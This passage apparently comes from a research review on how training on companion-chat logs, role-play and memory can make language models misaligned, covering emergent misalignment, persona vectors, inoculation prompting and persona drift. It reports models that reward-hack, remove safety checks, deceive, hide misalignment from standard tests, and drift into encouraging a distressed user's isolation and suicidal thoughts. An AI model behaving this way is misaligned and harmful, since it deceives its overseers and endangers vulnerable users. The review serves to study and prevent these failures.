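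Models trained on wrong answers became more misaligned the less they believed those answers. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In conversation, the trained models repeated the kind of errors they had learned, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answers a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict between what a model states and what it believes causes the misalignment.

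Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which OpenAI's judge counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

In a more realistic test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time and built two training datasets for each false fact. They generated one by telling a model to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, and the other by giving the model a coherent story about a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both datasets contained only questions and answers. Training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, and the resulting models generally believed the false fact more. The datasets also differed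 in wording, so belief may not be the only cause of the difference in misalignment.

A companion model might face a similar conflict when it tells a user, "I lay awake thinking about you," if it represents the claim as false. No one appears to have tested whether training on such sentences has the same effect. If it does, a well-developed fictional world might make the training safer, because the claim would be true within the story.

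Content filters would be little help. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the false-fact examples, though it and another judge caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Could companion logs have the same effect?

Companion logs resemble the datasets that have caused emergent misalignment. Both consist of user messages and replies, and a model wrote most of the replies. If the developer trains only on the companion's side, as Vetter and colleagues did, the model doesn't learn to imitate abuse that users type, unless users have edited it into the companion's replies.

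But this resemblance isn't conclusive. Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write their pairs around themes they had chosen for their link to harmful features. A company's logs contain a lot of ordinary conversation about work, dinner and television, which could keep the model's character from changing.

Harmful replies would therefore have to make up a large enough share of the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000, bad health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code did so at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, before the model's answers showed any problem. These thresholds aren't universal, and guilt trips might have to make up a larger share because they are milder than dangerous medical advice. In the earlier calculation of how clinginess compounds, the share of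 clingy replies rose from 5% to 25% over ten rounds of retraining.

The harmful replies would also have to look like the model's own behaviour. When a pirate in an adventure story makes a threat, the role explains it, so the model can learn to threaten people only when it plays a pirate. Many logs provide less explanation. Lee and Joseph found that most Character.AI bots have almost no description, so possessiveness from one of them would be harder to attribute to its role. Separate experiments address how far role-play affects a model outside its role.

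Reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, may be a closer parallel to engagement training than sabotage is. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to remove safety checks and to deceive, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. Hu and colleagues similarly found a modest spread of dishonesty in the therapy simulations. On present evidence, a companion trained to exploit its users' reactions seems more likely to become somewhat less honest than to become broadly malicious.

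### Can good data repair the damage?

Further fine-tuning can quickly repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure code answers, then fine-tuned it on secure ones. After about 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

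The invented calculation fails here, because if a model added up evidence that way, thousands of bad replies would make the villain persona too certain for 120 good ones to overturn. The persona seems more like a setting that recent training can move in either direction. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the data near the end of training most carefully. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on its users' chats is working at that stage.

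The original habit can remain after retraining fixes a model's general behavior. The model retrained on health advice stopped giving harmful answers in general, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A companion maker could likewise remove a model's general nastiness by retraining it on pleasant conversations, yet the model might still plead when users say goodnight.

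Other repairs have been less complete. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on wrong trivia answers, then trained them on the correct ones. The test was strict, because the team counted only the worst of ten answers to each question. Average harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model recovered best, dropping from 0.80 to 0.18.

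The models' descriptions of themselves improved more than their behaviour. Their stated preference for harmful options fell from 0.92 to 0.09, close to the original models' zero. A repaired companion's own answer would therefore be poor evidence of whether it is still manipulative.

A repair, such as mixing in harmless data, may also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data could look aligned in standard tests but misbehave when the prompt mentioned coding.

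Retraining on good examples is also harder if the company keeps rewarding the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues added large amounts of safety data while training chatbots on user feedback, but this barely reduced the manipulation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, nothing was pushing the model back towards insecure code.

### Do bad traits spread more easily than good ones?

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as easily as bad behaviour does, but in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its assistant Claude had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

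Other results suggest the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that shaping a model's values during pretraining gave it no meaningful protection against later training on bad advice. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, training models on scenarios that resembled a blackmail test reduced blackmail but not misalignment in separate audits.

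The effects of bad data don't always spread, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chats and tasks, it behaved about as well as a model trained on documents about aligned AI. In Wang and colleagues' repair experiment, training on good health advice improved answers on many other subjects, although it was restoring a character the model had recently had.

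Some of the apparent difference between how easily training makes a model worse and how easily it makes one better may come from where the models start. A well-trained assistant gives almost no harmful answers to the standard questions, so even a small change for the worse is easy to see. Training meant to improve it has to remove the failures that earlier training left behind, which are presumably the hardest to remove. A fair comparison would start from a model with middling behaviour and train it equally hard in both directions.

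Until someone runs that comparison, a company that trains its companion model to accept a user's goodbye shouldn't assume the model will also accept the user's new boyfriend.

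## Does role-play in the training data change the model outside the role?

In companion logs, the model often plays jealous lovers, villains and captors, mostly because users asked it to. Training on these characters' lines can change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for such a role. In the experiments so far, the change was usually small when the training data showed that the model was playing a part, and larger when it didn't. None of these experiments used logs from a company that makes companion models.

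### Villains weaken refusals

*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98.5% of harmful requests, while the role-play models refused 74.8% on average. The size of the drop depended heavily on the character. The model trained to play Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5%, while the Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94%.

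Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's safety training, which may explain the small losses among the kinder characters, but it can't explain the result for Freddy Krueger. However, each model was trained to play only one character, so the experiment can hardly distinguish a model playing a villain from one whose own limits have weakened.

A companion maker normally trains one model on many characters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *The Rise of Darkness*. They labelled 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures in which villains supplied between 0% and 50% of the dialogue. As the share rose, the model got steadily worse at multiple-choice questions about offensive and biased language. It also got better at imitating its characters' knowledge and style, which is the change a company would notice. However, the questions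 test whether a model recognises an insult, so a model that fails them won't necessarily insult anyone.

### How persona vectors measure a trait

Refusals are a crude measure of character. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to one trait, such as sycophancy. OpenAI's autoencoder search began with millions of unnamed features, whereas Anthropic begins with a trait that a researcher has described in words:

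1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, such as "be evil" and "be kind", and a set of ordinary questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers average its internal activity over the answers that show the trait (h₊) and over those that don't (h₋), then subtract: v = h₊ − h₋. The result, v, is the persona vector.
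4. They check the vector by steering the model with it. If adding the "evil" vector makes the model propose unethical acts, the direction affects the trait and doesn't merely accompany it.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these directions first appear. They could extract vectors from the open model OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and vectors from the early stages still steered the finished chat model. A company that fine-tunes a companion is therefore probably strengthening or weakening an existing tendency toward cruelty or flattery, not creating a new one.

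### Forecasting what a chat will teach

Persona vectors can also help a developer predict what a training example will do. Let x be the conversation so far, y the reply in the training data, and y′ the reply the model would have written itself. The projection difference is

Δ = [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v / |v|,

where h is the model's average activity over the reply. In words, Δ measures how much further the training reply lies along the trait's direction than the model's own reply does. A flattering reply teaches little flattery to a model that would have flattered anyway.

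Anthropic tested this forecast on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on samples with a high projection difference, a low one, or chosen at random. Models trained on the high samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low samples typically showed less. This was still true when a language model had first removed the samples that openly displayed the trait.

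Some of the samples that the language model missed were requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector. This makes some sense, because a partner in a romantic scene tends to go along with whatever the user proposes. A model trained on these samples might also become more agreeable outside role-play, such as when a user asks whether to quit his job. If so, a selection method that over-samples romance, like the one Meta's engineers caught, would also increase sycophancy.

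The result doesn't show that romantic role-play makes a model possessive. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and sycophancy might make a companion less likely to object when a user leaves. The two models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the method needs only a description of a trait, so a companion maker could build a vector for possessiveness and use it to score its own logs.

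An ordinary content filter wouldn't replace this check, because data that strengthens an unwanted trait can pass screening, as it did in the LMSYS test.

### Adding the trait to keep it out

A developer who can't remove the risky samples could try to train the model on them without it picking up the trait. Anthropic first tried subtracting the persona vector while the trained model was answering. This reduced the trait but also made the model less capable.

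In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the unwanted vector throughout training and removes it before release. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the model's output more like the training data. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic enough to match the data, training pushes the weights less in that direction. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine and found little or no loss on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

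MMLU doesn't measure every trait a companion maker would want to keep. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with several alternatives in nine experiments, each using training data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one experiment, the wanted trait was answering in French, but the training answers also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often preserved less of the wanted one.

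The paper's own method trains a small add-on to produce unwanted behavior, attaches it during the main training and then discards it. One version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted trait, but the margins of error were too wide to show which method was better.

The trade-off could be worse for a companion model. Speaking French has little to do with giving dangerous advice, but a company may want the same trait in one character and not in another, such as menace in a vampire but not in a study partner. A method that suppresses menace in general might make the vampire less convincing.

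### Does a model come to believe its role?

A model could play a captor for thousands of conversations without adopting the captor's outlook. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested something close to this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using historical figures, such as Darwin, who believed things we now know to be false.

Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Then they trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters and measured how far the scores for the characters' false beliefs, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", moved towards 1.

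The team also wrote each false claim into the model's own reply and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they checked whether the model would reason from the claim when answering a related question.

The study compared three kinds of training. Character fine-tuning used 300 questions and answers in the character's voice. Open Character Training started from a short description of the character's outlook and used DPO to make in-character replies more likely than the model's usual ones. It then trained the model on the character's reflections about itself. The third kind used harmful data to produce emergent misalignment.

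| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After character fine-tuning, the model gave in-character answers to 98% of questions about its identity, but its judgments of what was true barely changed. When challenged, it often withdrew an in-character claim while still speaking as the character. Emergent misalignment changed these judgments much more, and the difference remained when the character models received the same amount of training. The comparison isn't perfectly even because the misaligned model's truth score covers claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities, where the shift was largest.

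Open Character Training had an intermediate effect. The model defended its character's beliefs about as firmly as the misaligned model defended its own false claims, but its truth scores moved less. This shift was clearer in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. The model also began to deny modern facts that people in its character's era would have rejected. So how deeply the model changes depends on how a developer trains the character, as well as on what the character says.

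This is somewhat reassuring about light role-play training. Sturgeon and colleagues left the character's description in the prompt when they tested the fine-tuned models, so they measured beliefs inside the role. Beliefs probably change less outside it, but that is an inference. The probe may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. And coercion doesn't require a false belief, since a model could write "You owe me that" even if it accurately represents that the user owes it nothing.

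Deeper character training can also make bad behaviour harder to spot. *Open Character Training* (2025), which introduced the method, compares two malicious models' replies to a user who has had enough of her husband. GPT-4o, misaligned by narrow fine-tuning, suggested hiring a hitman. A small Llama model trained to have a malicious character responded with sympathy for her feeling trapped and raised the possibility that people stay married out of habit. This is a single, hand-picked comparison, but the Llama reply is much closer to what a coercive companion might say, and few filters would stop it.

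### An illustration: one line, stored two ways

Suppose a user wants a frightening scene and picks a character described as "Adrian, your possessive ex in a psychological thriller". She writes, "I'm going out tonight," and Adrian gives her the scene she wanted by answering, "No, you're not. You're mine."

If the company stores Adrian's description with the exchange, a model trained on both can learn to write possessive lines for characters who are supposed to be possessive. If it stores only the two messages, the reply looks like an answer to an ordinary person with evening plans, and the model may learn to claim ownership of users who say they are going out.

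An engineer could remove the fictional frame during ordinary data preparation, for example by exporting only the last few messages or replacing thousands of character descriptions with one standard prompt. Often there is little framing to remove, since most Character.AI bots never had a full description. Some stories are still recognizable as fiction without one, such as a scene in which a vampire forbids a knight to pass the castle gate, but Adrian's line could come from a real boyfriend.

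Projection difference shows why the frame should matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Adrian's reply scores 9 on a possessiveness vector. Given his description, the untrained model would have written something almost as menacing, with a score of 8, so Δ is 1. Without the description, it would have written "Have fun!", with a score of 1, so Δ is 8. The reply is identical, but the forecast change is eight times as large. (In practice, the description would also change the score of Adrian's own reply somewhat.)

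*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) leads to the same prediction by a different argument, because Adrian's description changes what sort of character would give this reply. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

If the training logs omit the descriptions that set up a role-play, a model trained on dark role-play that users requested may become possessive in general, but this is still a hypothesis. Testing it directly would require training two copies of a model on the same companion logs, one with the descriptions and one without. No published study seems to have done this, but several have tested the same idea on other data.

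### Does a label keep the trait inside the role?

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They told GPT-5 to be an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant and had it answer thousands of ordinary questions about health, careers or car maintenance. They then fine-tuned two open models on the questions and answers, apparently without that instruction, which is like training on Adrian's line without his description. The models showed the trait on subjects outside their training data, and sycophancy and hallucination spread more strongly than evil did.

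In a second experiment, the team put a short tag, such as "persona: evil", before 500 questions with malicious answers. They also included the same 500 questions without the tag, paired with good answers. The resulting models showed the trait strongly when the tag was present and stayed near their original level when it was absent.

This supports the hypothesis, but the second experiment added good answers as well as a tag, so the tag may not explain the whole effect. Companion logs contain many pleasant characters, who could provide a similar contrast if their descriptions are also kept in the training data.

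Inoculation prompting isolates the effect of the label better because it leaves the training replies unchanged. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted trait, then removed it before testing. In their simplest example, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when tested.

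The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This held for models trained on three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. A control instruction with similar wording that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think the first instruction makes the bad replies less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

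A character description may therefore work as an accidental inoculation, but only if it calls for the behaviour. Another paper on the technique, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. "Adrian, your possessive ex" should therefore work well, but "Adrian, 29, loves coffee" should work badly because it would make almost no model possessive.

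A developer could check this with little effort by giving each description to the untrained model and counting how often its replies turn possessive. If they rarely do, the possessive lines in the log need a better label or should be removed. Tan and colleagues also found that labeling only part of a dataset can work. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French. A companion maker might similarly label the lines of its villains and leave those of its study partners unlabeled.

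### How role-play can bring the trait back

Inoculation ties a trait to a context more than it erases it, which may be a problem for companion models if they are used in that same context. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers put the same questions in a prompt about preparing class materials. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

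Another of their experiments used role-play directly. The training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, all in an unusual format. When asked their name in that format, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when the training instruction was restored.

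Similar instructions could also trigger the Hitler persona, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters." "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but made others claim to be Hitler up to 90% of the time. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, the problem appeared only when the test prompt was very similar to that prompt.

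If companion models behave the same way, keeping Adrian's description would protect someone who uses the model with no character set, but perhaps not someone who chats with a gentle boyfriend character. Some of Adrian's behaviour could leak into the gentle boyfriend because both descriptions set up a romance, give the character a name and ask the model to stay in role.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible way to find such leaks. It found that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. A developer could use the same measure to find the harmless characters that put the model in internal states closest to those produced by the villains.

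Training a model on its own answers can also reduce the leakage. *Conditional misalignment* reports training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 showed broader misalignment only when given the exact training instruction, and then in about 12% of answers, compared with about 22% after training on the other model's. The benefit didn't hold for every model tested. Companion logs probably fall between the two cases, since an earlier version of the model wrote most of the replies and users edited some of them.

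Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, combined an inoculation prompt with examples of GPT-4.1 describing itself. The combination worked better than either method alone and reduced misalignment under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. However, they tested it on only one dataset, and it required 50% more training examples. A companion maker would also have to decide whose self-description to use, since users may not want a companion that calls itself GPT-4.1.

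Testing the model without assigning it a character could therefore miss most of the damage. To find out whether the Adrian training data has affected the other characters, a developer would have to load the easygoing study partner with her usual description, tell her about dinner with friends, and see whether she objects.

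## Can long conversations and memory shift a persona without retraining?

A long conversation can shift a model's persona without changing its weights, and a memory feature can carry some of that shift into later chats. However, experiments on memory have mostly measured sycophancy. In the one study that followed a chatbot with memory for four weeks, the chatbot became more distant rather than clingier.

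### How far is a model from its assistant persona?

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's internal activity that measures how close the model is to its trained assistant persona. Lu and colleagues computed it for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method resembles the one for persona vectors, but it compares the assistant with a large cast of characters:

1. With a language model's help, the researchers listed 275 character types, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each.
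2. The model under study answered 240 questions in each role, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. It also answered the questions as itself.
3. A judge model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't.
4. They averaged the model's activity over the remaining answers to get one vector per character, then compared these vectors with the assistant's.

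If a is the model's average activity when it answers as itself, and r₁ to rₙ are the vectors of the characters it fully played, the axis is

v = a − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n.

The team also searched for the direction in which the character vectors varied most, without using the assistant's own vector. This direction was similar to v, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near the assistant end and ghosts, bards and leviathans near the other. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to be a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

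### Which conversations move a model?

Next, the team had three frontier models play users and talk to each open model. Every pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. Coding and writing caused little drift, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI caused much more, whichever model played the user.

Four kinds of user message tended to come before a reply far from the assistant end:

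- pressing the model to reflect on its own nature
- demanding to know what its experiences feel like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and how-to questions kept models close to their default persona. People presumably talk to companion models more about painful things than about tasks like these.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on that message than on where it was before. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider-trading tips and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the assistant's range and refused half the time when asked about a fake passport. So a companion that drifts during a tearful conversation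 may recover when the subject changes.

Real chat logs suggest that a chatbot's own earlier messages also affect what it writes later. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of nineteen people who had shown delusional thinking. A language model marked each message that endorsed a delusion, and the team estimated how much these messages raised the odds of further ones. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker effect on its later messages, but that effect took about two and a half turns to halve, so the effects of successive messages could accumulate. On average, the accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, the largest of the four influences the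 team measured.

These patterns over time come from a small group of users, many of whom felt that chatbots had harmed them, and a persistent topic could produce similar patterns. A chatbot can also endorse a delusion without changing persona. But *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found in similar logs that every user had talked with a chatbot that claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity with them.

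Coding may carry more risk of persona drift than 15-turn conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at various points and asked the model in each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared its answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of equal length. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they sounded like the trained assistant.

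The change was usually mild. For example, a model might say it prefers Python instead of explaining that it has no preferences. The change was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily over the session. Text from unrelated or shuffled sessions shifted models about as much, so the particular history was probably not the cause. A short reminder of the intended persona, with a sample reply, reversed the drift in nearly all the models it was tried on.

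### From sympathetic listener to romantic partner

Models are more likely to behave harmfully when their persona is further from the assistant, though distance doesn't guarantee harm. Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations with a model in one of the 275 roles, then followed each opening with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

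Llama 3.3 70B was cautious at the start of the conversation in which it ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. When a simulated user in distress grew attached to it, Llama replied that its main goal was to provide assistance. Later it told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them, and Anthropic's summary of the study describes it as gradually taking on the role of a romantic companion. The user stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind, an idea Llama endorsed.

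Qwen drifted in a similar way with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen promised to be with them forever and never to ask them to change.

In these case studies, a person or another model imitated users whose behaviour might lead to trouble, so we can't tell from them how often real conversations go this way. The models also didn't quite show a coercive persona, because they went along with the users' withdrawal but didn't use guilt or threats to bring it about. A companion that repeats a user's claim that it is all she needs poses a different danger from one that makes her feel guilty for going out.

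### What activation capping does and costs

Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which stops a model's activity from moving too far from the assistant end. Let h be the activity at one layer of the model, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position on the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the position up to 5.

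The team applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of assistant and role-play answers, about where an average assistant answer falls.

According to the paper, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts used a persona to get around the models' safety training, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. The researchers picked the best of many settings partly on these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well capping works. When they replayed the distressing conversations with capping on, Llama recognised signs of severe distress, and both models suggested the user connect with other people.

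None of the four ability tests measures how well a model plays a character, which is the ability a companion maker would expect capping to harm. With capping on, Qwen still took the role of the insider-trading broker but steered requests towards legal alternatives. A vampire character held to the assistant's usual range might likewise remain a vampire in name but start recommending healthy communication, as an assistant would. A companion maker could instead limit each character to its own normal range, but the study didn't test that.

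### Drift in the other direction

A companion that starts far from the assistant can also drift towards it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models gradually lost the knowledge, style and consistency of their assigned characters over long dialogues, especially when the user had a task to complete. In conversations about the character itself, the models' general instruction-following approached that of the same models without a character. Companion users complain of the same blandness after updates, but here it develops within a conversation, without an update.

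Memory can help prevent persona drift. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system that periodically refreshes a stored "memory anchor" during a conversation. In long role-play dialogues, this kept characters more consistent than a fixed description at the start did. In a 100-turn game of Werewolf, in which players accuse and try to persuade each other, refreshing the anchor reduced drift in three of four models. Drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008 in GPT-4o-mini but rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.015, in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

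A memory that repeats the intended character should stabilise it, but memory becomes a problem when it describes the character the companion has drifted into.

### How memory can carry drift forward

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually place a fixed set of stored memories at the start of each new conversation, according to *PersistBench*. If a companion app does the same, drift can pass from one chat to the next:

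1. The companion's persona drifts during a conversation.
2. The app condenses the conversation into a summary or a few notes and stores them.
3. When the user opens a new chat, the app puts the notes ahead of her first message, alongside the character's description.
4. The model writes a reply that fits everything in front of it, including the notes, so the session begins with some of the old drift.
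5. The app condenses this session too, and the next one starts from there.

Take the student with the easygoing study partner again, in three invented sessions.

In the first session, a user panics the night before an exam and writes that nobody understands her. The companion comforts her, and over an hour its replies shift from "You know this material" to "I'm the only one who really gets you." The app stores the memory "She feels that I'm the only one who understands her."

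**In session two,** she mentions she is going to dinner with friends. Because the note is in its context, the companion asks, "Do they understand you the way I do?" With an empty memory, it would have told her to have fun. She apologises and stays another ten minutes. The app stores a new note, "She apologised for choosing her friends over me."

In the third session, she opens a new chat to ask about photosynthesis. The companion begins, "You came back. I wasn't sure you would." Its description still includes the word "easygoing", but two notes about a jealous relationship now appear beside it.

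Nobody has retrained the model, and clearing its memory would make it easygoing again. The loop also depends on what the app saves. A note that said only "biology exam on Thursday" would have carried no jealousy into session two. Companions may be more prone to this loop than assistants, since the open-source companion projects that Feng and colleagues examined more often saved the model's own conclusions about the relationship.

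Some users preserve a persona manually. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes people who used elaborate rituals and coded messages to transfer the memory of "their" chatbot between sessions and check that it was still the same one.

Whether drift keeps growing depends on how much of it survives the summary. Let dₙ be the drift at the end of session n, s the drift that each session adds, and m the fraction that memory carries over. Then

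dₙ₊₁ = m·dₙ + s.

If each session adds s to the drift and memory carries m times the existing drift into the next session, the drift levels off at s/(1 − m) when m is below 1. With s = 1, it stays at 1 without memory, levels off at 2 when half carries over, and reaches 10 when nine-tenths does. If m is 1 or more, the drift grows without limit. Real drift won't follow so simple a rule, but the formula shows why a small shift in each session can matter if memory carries most of it forward.

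A developer could estimate m by running the same companion with different memory settings. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes a benchmark with a suitable design, ANCHOR, which evaluates persona collapse and drift over 2,008 conversations with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three memory configurations.

### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Researchers have tested memory's effect on sycophancy more thoroughly than its effect on other traits. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

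Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points, while the full chat history raised it by 12. For Claude Sonnet 4, the profile added 33 points and the full history added 2. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the profile added 16 points and the full history added 4.

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. GPT-5.1, however, showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with full histories but not with profiles, and even unrelated conversations raised its sycophancy rate by 15 points.

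The amount of context seems to matter less than its content. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports 80,433 trials by Prasad on six models, in which sycophancy depended much more on whether earlier turns leaned towards agreement or correction than on the length of the conversation.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked at what happens to a conversation when a memory system condenses it. They generated short chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. Their main measure was

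sycophancy = P(the model picks the user's wrong answer | it answered correctly without any context).

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 with the full chat and with three commercial memory systems.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

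Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. Mem0 tended to store what the user believed and drop the assistant's corrections, so the model later received the user's mistake without the reply to it. The rate with Mem0 was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had explicitly accepted the correction.

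When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary that covered both speakers, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and recall of facts improved slightly. So memory doesn't have to make a model this sycophantic. But the summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, and the team expects them to get worse as a history grows.

This repair could backfire for a drifting companion. It worked because the assistant's side of the conversation contained the correction. In session one, the student's companion supplied the harmful line itself, and a summary that accurately covered both sides would preserve it. Zep may show this effect, because it seemed to retain the assistant's stance. Its sycophancy rate was 24.8% after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one.

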